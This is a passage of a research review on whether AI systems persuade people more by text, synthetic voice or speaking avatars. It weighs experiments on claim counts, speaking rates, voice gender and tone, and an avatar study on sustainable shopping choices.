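But the restriction changed the length and speed of the replies as well as the number of claims, so the experiment can't show that the claims alone caused the loss. The debaters' results also don't fully fit the explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to their conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or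 something else about their conversations compensated for having fewer claims.

### How much fits into 14 minutes of speech?

The median conversation in the first study lasted 14 minutes and had six turns, each made up of a message from the participant and a reply. Six replies of 294 words come to about 1,760 words. An AI speaking 150 words a minute would need nearly 12 minutes to say them, which would leave the participant a little over two minutes, or about 22 seconds per turn.

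Reading is faster than speaking. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. The figure for reading aloud was 183.

| | Words per minute | Time for 1,760 words |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reading | 238 | 7.4 minutes |
| Speech at the pace of reading aloud | 183 | 9.6 minutes |
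| Speech at 150 words a minute | 150 | 11.7 minutes |
| Very fast speech | 275 | 6.4 minutes |

The figure of 150 words a minute is a round number for ordinary speech. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a study of reading and listening rates, describes silent reading as almost twice as fast as typical speech. If people read 240 to 260 words a minute, they would speak at a little above 120 or 130. Reading a prepared text aloud is faster than ordinary speech, and an AI's voice could be closer to that pace.

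A synthetic voice can also speak faster than most people do. According to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, several studies found that listeners still understand speech well at up to 275 words a minute. At that speed, an AI could deliver all six replies in less time than most people need to read them. But elaboration takes more than understanding each sentence, and a listener may have no time left to think of objections.

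The 14-minute median includes conversations with human persuaders, who took much longer to reply than the AI. The conversations with AI may therefore have been shorter than 14 minutes, which would make it even harder to speak the AI's six replies in the same amount of time.

### Why slowed text is only a rough stand-in for voice

The restriction behind the 4.2-point loss was much more severe than the limit that speech imposes. The restricted AI produced 55 words every 92 seconds, while a voice at 150 words a minute could say 230 in that time, about four times as many. The loss is therefore a poor estimate of what an AI would lose by speaking.

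The restricted AI also wrote more concisely, making roughly one claim every 30 words, judging by the averages, compared with one every 50 when unrestricted. A talking AI could also speak more concisely.

We can use these figures for a rough estimate of the cost of speaking. The restriction cut the number of claims to about a third, and the effect fell by 4.2 points. If the missing claims caused the whole loss, and every halving costs the same amount, then each halving costs about 2.6 points. (Counting a fixed loss per claim would fit less well. At the 0.3 points per claim from the earlier UK study of political issues, losing 25 claims would have cost 7.5 points.)

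Suppose a talking AI gets 7.4 minutes, the time people would need to read all six of its written replies. It can say about 1,110 words. With its usual wording, it would make about 22 claims instead of 35 and lose about 1.7 points. If it were as concise as the restricted AI, it could make about 37 claims and lose nothing. This estimate accounts only for how much the AI can say, and assumes that a claim persuades a listener as much as a reader. That is doubtful for the concise version, which would make a claim every 12 seconds.

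Slowed text differs from voice in other ways too. People waited a minute and a half for a reply, which then appeared all at once. They may have spent the wait thinking of objections, or their attention may have wandered. Listeners hear the reply during that time, so they have less chance to do either. Readers could also go back over a reply, and they heard no tone of voice.

Users would probably not listen to all of the AI's written replies if it read them aloud. A 294-word reply takes almost two minutes to say. Someone who interrupts after 20 seconds has heard about 50 words, roughly as many as the restricted AI wrote. The user's patience may therefore limit a talking AI more than its speaking rate does.

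Speech would also change how the AI compares with people. The human debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, including thinking time, and the platform stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited. In a spoken debate, they could talk about as fast as the AI. If the AI's lead comes from how much information it can deliver, that lead should shrink, mainly because the people would speed up. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that people may be more or less persuasive in spoken and face-to-face settings, where rapport and the speaker's standing may matter more.

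### Is a long list of arguments a cue?

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade more. Each claim may add a little to the case. People may also be more likely to hear the argument that appeals to them. Or they may take the sheer number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. Only the last explanation involves the peripheral route.

The Elaboration Likelihood Model covers these processes, but it has no rule for how much content a channel can carry. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* lists the number of arguments as an example of a cue. A channel with room for fewer arguments changes the message before anyone processes it. Voice did not have this disadvantage in the worked example, because text and voice carried the same arguments.

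Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The effects of involvement on responses to argument quantity and quality*, tested whether the number of arguments works as a cue. As in the 1981 experiment, students considered a graduation exam that would start either the next year or in ten years. This time they read the case for it, which made three or nine arguments, either strong or weak. They then rated the proposal on four nine-point scales, such as good or bad and wise or foolish, and listed their thoughts.

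| | Nine strong arguments instead of three | Nine weak arguments instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Exam in ten years (low involvement) | More agreement | More agreement |
| Exam next year (high involvement) | More agreement | Less agreement |

Students with little at stake responded to the number of arguments, whatever their quality. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to quality. For them, extra arguments made a strong case more persuasive and a weak one less persuasive, presumably because each weak argument gave them another thing to object to.

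Cutting nine arguments to three removes about the same proportion as cutting 37 claims to 12. If speech forces an AI to leave out a similar proportion of its case, the AI should become less persuasive to people who don't care about the issue. Among people who do care, it should become less persuasive if its arguments are strong and more persuasive if they are weak.

The comparison is loose because several fact-checkable claims can support a single argument. An AI that cites four statistics about hospital waiting times has made four claims, but arguably only one argument. The 37 claims in a typical conversation may therefore support far fewer arguments.

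Other experiments give the prediction mixed support. Tormala and Petty (2007) consider it well established that messages with more persuasive information tend to persuade more, up to a point. They add that large amounts of specious information can persuade people who aren't thinking very carefully. But the 1987 study *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* found no significant overall difference between nine arguments and three. Its arguments were of moderate quality, and it raised involvement by letting students vote on the questions in their final exam.

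*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) found something close to the opposite pattern. In the first of two experiments, 207 students read an interview in which a university administrator gave either two or six arguments for a proposal, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Earlier in the interview, the administrator had either praised or insulted undergraduates. Students who expected to discuss the same topic at a later session had a reason to think about it. They changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than after reading two, and the administrator's likability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss a different topic were persuaded more by the likable administrator, and the number of arguments made no difference.

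If the arguments were reasonably good, the result for the involved students is easy to explain, because six good arguments give a careful reader more to agree with than two. The result for the other students conflicts with the idea that the number of arguments is a cue. They may not have needed to count arguments because they already had a more striking cue, an administrator who had just praised or insulted people like them.

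If that explanation is right, the number of arguments might matter less in voice than in text for people who are barely thinking, though no experiment has tested this. Someone reading a text chatbot has few obvious signs of how good its case is, and one of them is the length of its answers. A listener can also go by how pleasant the voice is.

In the study of AI and expert humans, the AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) treat message length as a cue for people who have little knowledge with which to judge the message. The larger lead fits this cue explanation, but it fits the central route equally well, because people who know less also have more to learn from 37 claims.

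Researchers could separate these explanations by varying both the number of claims and how convincing they are. Running the same study with voice would show whether listeners respond to the number of claims as readers do.

### Did the AI's effect fade faster?

If the AI persuaded people by overwhelming them with claims, the seventh postulate suggests that its effect should have faded faster than the slower human persuaders' effect. Hackenburg and colleagues make this comparison and reason that long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to evaluate the AI's claims and argue against them.

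In September 2026 they surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at the follow-up | 95% interval at the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI kept 14% of its effect (interval about 3% to 26%) and the human persuaders kept 5% (interval 0% to about 26%). There was no sign that the AI's effect had faded faster, but the intervals are too wide to say that it faded more slowly.

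The result is weak evidence against the idea that people accepted the AI's claims without thinking. The prediction about durability applies to two changes of the same size, but the AI's was almost twice as large to begin with. The researchers also didn't measure how much people had thought about the messages. Both groups of persuaders may have worked through the same route, in which case the model doesn't predict that one effect would outlast the other.

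Most of the AI's effect had faded by the follow-up, so a difference of one or two points between channels at the end of a conversation would be very hard to detect after 10 months.

### What changes when the user speaks?

Voice usually changes how people answer an AI as well as how they receive its words. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared spoken and typed answers in 252 interviews conducted by an AI. Spoken answers contained 236% more words but covered only 28% more themes. People found both ways of answering about equally easy, but 55% preferred typing, for comfort and privacy.

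The study shows that people say more when they can talk, but it doesn't measure elaboration. The AI in these interviews asked questions and didn't try to persuade anyone, so the participants had no arguments to weigh.

Debates are closer to persuasion. In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, Jain and Wang (2026) analysed 957 debates between business students and an AI that took the opposite side on questions such as what Netflix should prioritise in its content strategy. The students chose whether to talk or type. When they talked, they used roughly twice as many words as when they typed (about 263 more) and repeated themselves more. They also covered a wider range of ideas, mostly because they said more, but a small difference remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

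Because the students chose the channel, they may have talked when they had more to say. Jain and Wang reduced this problem by adjusting for the case under discussion and by comparing the same students across debates, since 92% of them used both channels. They can't rule out that students chose to talk on days when they felt better prepared.

The range of ideas in these debates is closer to elaboration than the length of an interview answer is, because people who weigh a message add thoughts of their own. But it is still a different measure. A student who spent the whole debate taking apart the AI's best argument would elaborate more, yet score lower, than one who listed five new proposals for Netflix without considering anything the AI had said. Jain and Wang stress that they measured breadth, not the quality of the arguments, and they didn't report whether anyone changed their mind.

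If talking leads people to produce more objections, it should make them harder to persuade. In Tomaino's experiments with text, people who argued back less changed their minds more. A spoken conversation could therefore have two opposing effects, as the AI's voice could make its case more appealing while speaking could help the user argue against it. Researchers could separate these effects with one study in which the AI speaks but the user types, and another in which the user speaks but the AI writes.

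Speaking also saves the user time. The students' spoken contributions averaged about 510 words per debate, which take less than three and a half minutes to say at 150 words a minute. In a 14-minute conversation, that would leave the AI more than 10 minutes, enough for about 90% of the words in its six written replies. By the earlier estimate, omitting the rest would reduce its persuasive effect by less than half a point.

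Researchers who use thought lists to compare elaboration between channels should collect every list the same way and count only the thoughts that respond to the AI's arguments. If voice users spoke their lists and text users typed them, the voice group would produce longer lists even if both groups had thought equally hard.

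## Does a voice make an AI more persuasive than text?

The direct way to test whether a voice makes an AI more persuasive is to randomly assign people to a text or voice version of the same AI and compare their attitudes afterwards, but few researchers have done this. As recently as October 2026, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (*The AI's Poker Face*) described the evidence comparing voice agents with text agents as sparse. Most of it comes from marketing studies in which an assistant recommends a product and researchers measure how much people like the brand.

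### Recipes by text and by voice

In *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022), Ischen, Araujo and colleagues had 450 Dutch adults ask a virtual assistant for a dinner recipe. The assistant offered three pasta dishes, then listed the eleven ingredients for the chosen one, naming brands for five of them. One group typed and read, a second spoke and listened, and a third spoke and listened but also saw the conversation as text on the screen.

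The text assistant seemed the most human, although the researchers had expected the voice to make the assistant seem more human, which might keep people from noticing that it was advertising. The table shows averages on seven-point scales, except for the number of brands people recognised afterwards.

| | Text | Voice | Voice with transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the assistant seemed | 4.20 | 3.59 | 3.84 |
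| Mental effort | 3.11 | 3.49 | 3.41 |
| Awareness of persuasion or selling | 4.55 | 4.29 | 4.54 |
| Brands recognised, out of five | 2.36 | 1.61 | 2.66 |
| Attitude to the brands | 5.00 | 4.84 | 5.05 |
| Intention to buy them | 4.19 | 4.21 | 4.30 |

The channel made little difference to attitudes. The text group liked the brands 0.16 points (about 0.12 standard deviations) more than the voice group did. The margin of error is about 0.2, so chance could easily explain the gap. The experiment had no group that received a recipe without brands, so we can't tell how much any of the assistants persuaded people.

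Ischen and colleagues suggest that readers had few clues about what the speaker was and imagined the rest, while listeners kept hearing that it was a machine. The voice was "Xander", a synthetic young male voice available in Google Chrome in 2020. An earlier study by Cho and colleagues had found the opposite, that voice seemed more human than text.

In the Elaboration Likelihood Model, seeming human would be a cue here, since it has no bearing on whether a brand of pasta is good. People who found the assistant more human liked the brands more, by about half a point for each point of human-likeness. By that calculation, text had an advantage over voice because it seemed more human, worth 0.30 points in attitudes and 0.32 in intention to buy.

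Yet the two groups were almost equally willing to buy. Something else about the voice may have offset its disadvantage. Or people who liked the recipe may have rated everything about the assistant generously, including its human-likeness. The researchers varied the channel, not how human the assistant seemed, so they can't show that human-likeness caused the better attitudes.

The other proposed mechanism was mental effort. Ischen and colleagues thought that a demanding voice might leave people less able to notice the advertising. Instead, people who reported more effort were more aware of it, and those who were more aware liked the brands slightly less. But this path changed attitudes by only about 0.01 points, and the voice group was less aware of the advertising on average than the text group.

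Effort is also a poor measure of elaboration, because people may have put it into making themselves understood. Showing a transcript hardly reduced the effort, so Ischen and colleagues suspect that it came from speaking to the assistant rather than listening to it.

The memory results more clearly support the idea that people take in less when they can't reread. Listeners recognised fewer brands than readers did, and the transcript removed that disadvantage. But the recipe contained no reasons to buy the brands, so the experiment can't show whether voice makes people less sensitive to the quality of arguments.

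The comparison may also have been biased in favor of voice. The final sample had 203 people in the text group but only 113 in the voice group, because more people dropped out when they had to talk. The researchers also excluded anyone who couldn't recall the assistant's recommendation. That was reasonable for a study of brand memory, but it removed the listeners who had found the voice hardest to follow. The voice had probably reduced their ability to think about the message the most.

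### A voice that stresses the right words

Prosody is the stress, pitch and rhythm of speech. In human conversation, it depends partly on what the listener already knows. If a customer has asked for a light camera, a good salesperson will stress the weight. Someone who stresses every word equally will sound scripted.

*Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 212 people who received a camera recommendation from a conversational agent. The study compared text, a standard synthetic voice and a voice whose prosody matched what the user knew at that point. The matched voice produced a more positive attitude to the brand than text. It also seemed more human and more personal, and these impressions statistically accounted for the difference in attitude.

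As with the recipes, seeming human would be a cue. The feeling of personal attention could also be a cue, if people liked the brand because the agent seemed attentive. But if that feeling led them to infer that the camera suited their needs, it gave them a relevant reason to want it. Stressing the right words can also make speech easier to follow, so the matched voice may have improved people's ability to think about the recommendation.

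If the researchers divided the participants evenly, each group had about 70 people. A difference between two groups of that size has to reach about a third of a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so small experiments tend to overestimate the effects they detect. The result is good evidence that a well-made voice can be more persuasive than text, but it doesn't reliably show how much more.

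In an earlier experiment, people found text more persuasive than either of two voices. Voorveld and Araujo, in *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, gave 180 people an online scenario with a recommendation from a smart speaker, from a voice on a smartphone or as text on a smartphone screen. Those who heard the smart speaker worried most about security, so part of the apparent effect of voice may come from the device.

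The order of these results suggests that speech quality matters. Text did best in the earliest experiment, the channels were about equal with a 2020 voice, and voice did better once its prosody improved. Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues likewise conclude that synthetic speech has to reach a certain quality before it seems more human. But the products and tasks also differed between the experiments, so the pattern could have other causes.

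The experiments with older voices are now mostly outdated as evidence about cues. Their participants clicked on a microphone and waited for a flat reply, whereas current systems can speak expressively and let the user interrupt. The finding about memory is more likely to still apply, because listeners can't reread speech without a transcript, however natural the voice is.

### OpenAI's separate tests of text and voice

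Other researchers have tested voice without comparing it fairly with text. For example, *Effects of voice assistant recommendations on consumer behaviour* compares written consumer reviews with spoken recommendations from a virtual assistant. This changes both the source and the channel, and people may trust other shoppers more than software.

The best-known example is OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on the company's first model trained end to end on text, vision and audio. Outside testers had worried that false information might be more persuasive when the model spoke it aloud, especially with emotion. OpenAI rated the model's risk from persuasion as low for voice and just inside the medium range for text.

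For text, OpenAI compared GPT-4o articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. Overall, the AI was no more persuasive than the human writers, though it did better in three of twelve comparisons. For voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Participants listened to an audio clip from a human or the AI, or spoke with one of them, and OpenAI measured the effect on their hypothetical party preferences.

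The AI's clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. These percentages have different baselines, so they don't show that the AI's clips were more persuasive than its conversations.

The different ratings don't show that text was more persuasive than voice either. OpenAI measured different outcomes in the two tests and compared the AI with people using the same channel. Suppose an article written by a person shifts opinion by 4 points and a spoken conversation with a person shifts it by 8. An AI that was as persuasive as the article but only 65% as persuasive as the conversation would shift opinion by 4 points in text and 5.2 in voice. It would be more persuasive in voice, even though it compared worse with people there.

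When OpenAI surveyed participants again a week later, the effect was 0.8% for the AI's conversations and −0.72% for its clips, both close to zero. OpenAI showed participants material supporting the other side only after this survey, so that material can't explain the fading.

The fast fading fits the Elaboration Likelihood Model's prediction for a change based on cues, but linking it to voice would require a text group that answered the same questions. The UK text study, where over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, can't serve as that comparison because it measured views on particular policies. Party preferences may return to normal faster because people have long-standing loyalties and hear about the parties all the time.

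The voice results are also more than two years old. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) studied phone scams with 4,100 participants in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. The best AI voices did as well as human callers in many of the experiments, according to their summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*. That suggests the gap between AI and human voices has narrowed, though it doesn't show how either compares with text.

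### A small group that could listen and read

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5, in both text and audio. The AI argued against each participant's view of a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants rated their agreement before, during and after a four-turn conversation. A control group talked with the AI about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

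The 24 people in the audio group changed their views significantly more than the control group did (p = 0.002), and so did the 32 people who had a similar conversation in text. This shows that GPT-5 could persuade people in both formats, but it is weak evidence about which worked better. A comparison between groups this small would reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. If the true difference were a tenth of a standard deviation, as in the large experiments with political video, a study would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

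The audio group also saw a transcript while they talked, so they could reread any argument they had missed. If voice mainly affects persuasion by making arguments harder to weigh, the transcript would remove much of the effect. This design would suit a test of a product that shows transcripts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of voice. Each audio clip also lasted at most 30 seconds, or about 75 words at an ordinary speaking rate.

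### Longer spoken conversations

In a larger test of voice, Frantzi and colleagues studied 616 UK participants' views on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some participants talked with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain one side, the other side or no particular position, but didn't tell it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded a short statement of their own opinion, to separate the AI's influence from the effect of putting a view into words.

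People's opinions moved toward whichever position the AI was assigned to argue, but they moved more when it argued that feminism has not gone far enough. Opinions also moved toward that view when the AI had no assigned position. A spoken AI can therefore shift opinion on a divisive subject without instructions to persuade.

The conversations were fairly sparse. They averaged about ten minutes and around 1,310 words between both speakers. In the study of AI and expert humans, the unrestricted text AI alone would have written more than that in six replies. Part of the difference comes from the design, because Frantzi and colleagues limited each reply to about 125 tokens (words or parts of words).

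The study also looked at sycophancy, a cue that should suit a friendly voice. A second AI model coded the transcripts for sycophancy, defined as reinforcing the user's opinion and avoiding any real challenge to it. Sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but wasn't associated with how much they changed their minds, which fits the central route better than the peripheral one. But nearly every conversation contained sycophancy, leaving few without it for comparison, and the researchers didn't assign it at random.

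There was no text group, so the study can't tell us whether the same model would have persuaded people more in writing.

Comparing a voice AI with a text AI isn't enough to isolate the effect of the voice, because people use the two channels differently. In a four-week trial described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked with ChatGPT every day by text, through a neutral voice or through an expressive one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that the expressive voice led to more small talk and fewer factual questions than text or the neutral voice. Text conversations more often involved step-by-step guidance and editing documents.

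The trial wasn't about persuasion, but if an expressive voice leads people into small talk, the AI may give them fewer arguments. A test of the voice alone would therefore need a fixed script.

### Male and female voices on the phone

If a voice persuades as a cue, changing the voice but keeping the arguments the same should change how persuasive the AI is. Ethan Busby and colleagues (2026) tested one such change, the speaker's apparent gender. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment, in which about 4,300 US adults took live phone calls from an AI.

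The researchers recruited participants in May and June 2025 and measured their views on government spending on national defence and aid to the poor. They then assigned each person to talk about one of these issues with a male- or female-sounding caller. They chose the issues because people often associate defence with men and aid to the poor with women.

According to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report, the experiment used 14 synthetic voices with various accents. The calls lasted two to three minutes. Software transcribed what the participant said, GPT-4o wrote a reply and a synthetic voice read it out. The AI asked for the participant's view, then gave several arguments for the opposite view.

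The calls shifted views towards the AI's position on average, and male and female voices were about equally persuasive. A simple comparison of two halves of a sample this large has a margin of error of about 0.06 standard deviations, so the result rules out all but a very small average advantage for either gender.

People changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women changed theirs more than men did. The researchers couldn't assign participants' gender, so the second finding doesn't show that gender itself made people easier to persuade.

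The average may hide differences between positions. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the team's summary of the project, describes "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. Male voices had no such penalty. The reported penalty is small and comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs another test. If the result holds up, listeners may be using the voice to judge whether the speaker has authority on a particular issue.

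Everyone in the experiment heard a voice, so it can't show whether a phone call persuades more than a text chat. It also varied only whether the voice was male or female, so other features of a voice could still matter. The researchers had told participants that they would be talking with an AI, and listeners may see little reason to think that a machine with a male voice knows more about defence than one with a female voice.

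This result is hard to count for or against the Elaboration Likelihood Model. Gender may not have been a cue for these listeners, in which case the model has nothing to explain. If it was a cue, a test would need to compare people with high and low involvement.

### Tone and other features of a voice

A voice's tone may matter more than its gender. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five randomised field experiments with 123,946 calls by a sales chatbot. Gentle and stern tones did better than a coquettish one. The apparent age of the voice had no overall effect, and gender mattered only in combination with tone.

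Jia and colleagues found no voice that worked best in all conditions. The effects varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the city and whether the call came on a weekday. The Elaboration Likelihood Model allows for such variation, but price offers a better test of it because people usually have more at stake when they buy something expensive. If tone works as a cue, it should matter less for expensive products. However, price is only a rough measure of involvement.

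A voice can also be more persuasive when it sounds like the listener's own, according to research reported in the University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026). This similarity is irrelevant to most issues, so it is a plausible peripheral cue, and voice cloning makes it easy to produce. But people might also listen more carefully to a voice like their own.

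Researchers can now vary a synthetic voice while controlling what it says. *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about medical symptoms, uses recommendations that the researchers wrote in advance. One voice is expressive, with audible breaths and hesitations, and the other is low, slightly slow and flat. The researchers set both to the same loudness so that neither would stand out just by being louder.

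The same method would work for a persuasive message, although the hesitations could have opposing effects on persuasion. They make a voice sound more human, but in experiments with human speakers hesitation is also a sign of uncertainty. A voice that seems more human but less sure of its case might be no more persuasive overall.

### How have the predictions about voice fared?

The table applies the model's predictions, described earlier, to this evidence. Many of those predictions depend on two assumptions about voice, also included in the table, that aren't part of the model.

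| Prediction or assumption | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People take in less from voice than from text (assumption) | Partly supported | Listeners recognised fewer brands than readers, and a transcript removed the difference. Nobody measured elaboration. |
| A voice makes an AI seem more human (assumption) | Depends on the voice | A 2020 synthetic voice seemed less human than text, while one with well-matched prosody seemed more human. |
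| Voice narrows the gap between strong and weak arguments | Untested | None of the comparisons varied argument quality. |
| Being able to pause and replay widens that gap | Untested | A transcript improved memory for brands, but the recipe had no arguments to weigh. |
| An appealing voice increases persuasion as a cue | Partly supported | Prosody and tone made a difference. Gender made none on average. |
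| An appealing voice helps more when involvement is low | Untested | The experiments didn't compare people with high and low involvement. |
| Changes based on the speaker's manner fade faster | Untested | The effect of GPT-4o's voice was near zero after a week, but OpenAI had no matching text group. |

The evidence contradicts none of the predictions, mostly because researchers haven't tested the ones that could fail. The supported predictions concern what people remember and whether the sound of a voice matters, and most theories of persuasion would make them too. The untested predictions about argument quality and involvement belong most clearly to the Elaboration Likelihood Model.

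The direct comparisons between voice and text show no consistent advantage for either. They involved recipes, cameras and other products, so they are a weak basis for predicting how persuasive a current voice model would be in a political argument. For a short, clear message, a reasonable guess is that a good voice would have a small advantage, similar to that of video over text in the large experiments with human speakers. For a long or technical argument, text may still be more persuasive, especially if the voice comes without a transcript.

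## Does a visible avatar add to the effect?

Under the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a visible avatar could help an AI persuade, hinder it or make no difference. Reviews of research on talking animated characters built long before modern chatbots found no consistent advantage in giving an agent a body, according to a summary by Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn in *Whale You Go Green?* (2026). Their own experiment at the MIT Media Lab, published in October 2026, compares speaking avatars with a text chatbot.

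### Four avatars and a text chatbot

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn randomly assigned 576 US adults to six groups of about 95. Four groups each talked aloud with a different avatar: a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a text chatbot, and a control group had no conversation. The researchers told participants that the Thunberg and Watson avatars were AI simulations and that the real women had not endorsed them.

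The conversations were about packaging and sustainable shopping and lasted at least five minutes. The researchers gave every agent the same facts, including footprint estimates for a plastic bottle and a refill pouch. An agent could bring up the refill comparison once, but otherwise gave figures only when asked. The agents presented the subject differently. For example, the whale described changes in the Arctic and linked shopping to its home and pod, while the Thunberg avatar appealed to moral consistency and to what other people were doing.

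Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two equally priced products in each of four categories: fruit, shampoo, snacks and soap. One product in each pair had less packaging, and participants scored a point each time they chose it. They also rated their pro-environmental attitudes on a seven-point scale.

The table shows the differences between groups, adjusted for starting scores and personal characteristics. An asterisk marks a difference that stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

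| | Sustainable choices (0–4), compared with control | Sustainable choices, compared with text | Attitudes (1–7), compared with control | Attitudes, compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 0.49* | 0.51* | 0.36* | 0.41* |
| Greta Thunberg | 0.61* | 0.60* | 0.22 | 0.27* |
| Emma Watson | 0.48* | 0.50* | 0.14 | 0.20* |
| Unnamed woman | 0.40* | 0.40* | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | – | −0.05 | – |

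All four avatars led people to make more sustainable choices, and their effects did not differ significantly. Only the whale improved attitudes compared with the control group. None of the avatars had a detectable effect on support for climate policies, or on willingness to share climate information or donate part of the study bonus.

### What the unnamed woman adds to text

The avatar of the unnamed woman is the fairest to compare with text, because the researchers gave it and the chatbot similar instructions and equally ordinary identities. People who talked with the avatar made 0.40 more sustainable choices out of four than people who used the chatbot (interval 0.10 to 0.67).

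Judging by the published intervals, the difference is roughly 0.4 standard deviations after adjusting for starting scores, about four times the advantage of political video over text. Groups of this size can reliably detect only differences at least about that large, so the estimate may well be too high. The lower end of the interval is close to the advantage of political video.

The avatar added a picture, a synthetic voice and spoken input together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered. The picture may have contributed little, because it was a still image with no lip movement or changes of expression. This makes the experiment better evidence about the effect of talking with an AI than about the effect of seeing one.

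The agents' words also varied. The researchers used software to sort their messages by persuasive technique, although nobody checked its labels against human judgement. It found questions that encourage reflection in 84% of the chatbot's passages and 72% of the unnamed woman's. Both agents had the same facts available but may not have mentioned them equally often.

The text chatbot surprisingly did no better than having no conversation, even though text chatbots changed many people's minds in the studies of politics and conspiracy theories. One likely reason is that this chatbot hardly argued. Conversations across the whole experiment averaged under six minutes and about 1,000 tokens, counting both sides. The chatbot also asked many questions, much like the motivational interviews that often did worst in Argyle and colleagues' experiments. The avatars therefore beat a weak text persuader,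 and a chatbot that made a detailed case for refills might have matched them.

Participants also didn't buy anything; they picked products on a screen shortly after a conversation about packaging. The control group made an average of 0.57 more sustainable choices the second time, perhaps because the questions and the repeated task drew attention to packaging. Comparing the groups accounts for that shared increase. But people who had just talked aloud with an agent may have felt more pressure to choose what it had recommended, which Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn acknowledge remains plausible.

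### Credibility and the whale

If the avatars worked as cues, people might have found them more credible than the chatbot. After the conversation, participants rated their agent's attractiveness, trustworthiness and expertise on seven-point scales. The unnamed woman and the chatbot both averaged 4.69, so credibility can't explain why that avatar did better. The Thunberg avatar, which had the largest effect on choices, averaged only 4.74.

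The whale was the exception, with an average of 5.32. Credibility statistically accounted for about 25% of its advantage over text in choices and 21% in attitudes. However, participants rated credibility at the end, and some may have given the whale high marks because it had already persuaded them. They also rated the whale's expertise (5.26) above the Thunberg avatar's (4.87), so they may have understood "expertise" differently when rating an animal.

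The whale may have persuaded people by what it said. First-person testimony appeared in 55% of its passages, compared with 10% of the unnamed woman's and 2% of the chatbot's. In their comments, 22 of the 97 people who talked with the whale mentioned affected animals, ecosystems or the animal's point of view. Only one person in all the other groups did so.

For someone who cares about wildlife, harm to whales is a reason to use less packaging, so the whale's story counts as an argument under the model's broad definition. A chatbot that typed the same story might have been just as persuasive. An earlier experiment, Pataranutaporn and Doudkin's *OceanChat* (2025), found that conversations with animated sea creatures increased sustainable intentions and preferences more than static approaches did. This suggests that conversation with a character helps, but the experiment didn't separate the effect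 of the character's story from that of its appearance.

### Two months later

About two months after the first session, 287 of the 576 participants returned, leaving 45 to 52 in each group. The table shows the average number of sustainable choices the returning participants made at each point.

| | Before the first conversation | Straight after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 2.02 | 2.86 | 3.24 |
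| Greta Thunberg | 2.20 | 3.35 | 3.13 |
| Emma Watson | 2.17 | 3.21 | 3.02 |
| Unnamed woman | 2.02 | 3.07 | 2.93 |
| Text chatbot | 2.08 | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Control | 1.98 | 2.56 | 2.71 |

After adjustment, the whale group made 0.66 more sustainable choices than the control group (interval 0.22 to 1.10). No other group differed significantly from the control, and no group had significantly better attitudes.

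This doesn't show that the whale's influence lasted while the human avatars' influence faded. The unnamed woman's advantage over the control was 0.26 choices, but the interval runs from −0.24 to 0.76, so her initial effect could have disappeared or grown. The whale also didn't do significantly better than the other three avatars combined (p = 0.056).

Dropout probably didn't cause the whale's advantage, because similar proportions returned from every group (46% to 55%) and the researchers weighted the results to account for measured differences. But those who returned were older, more agreeable and more conscientious than those who didn't, so the result may not apply to everyone.

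The model's prediction about durability is also difficult to test here, because participants could take part in another session with the same agent between the two main ones. The follow-up therefore measures the effect of a series of conversations and can't show how long the effect of one conversation lasts. A software fault left only 142 people with usable records of the extra session.

### Talking with an older self

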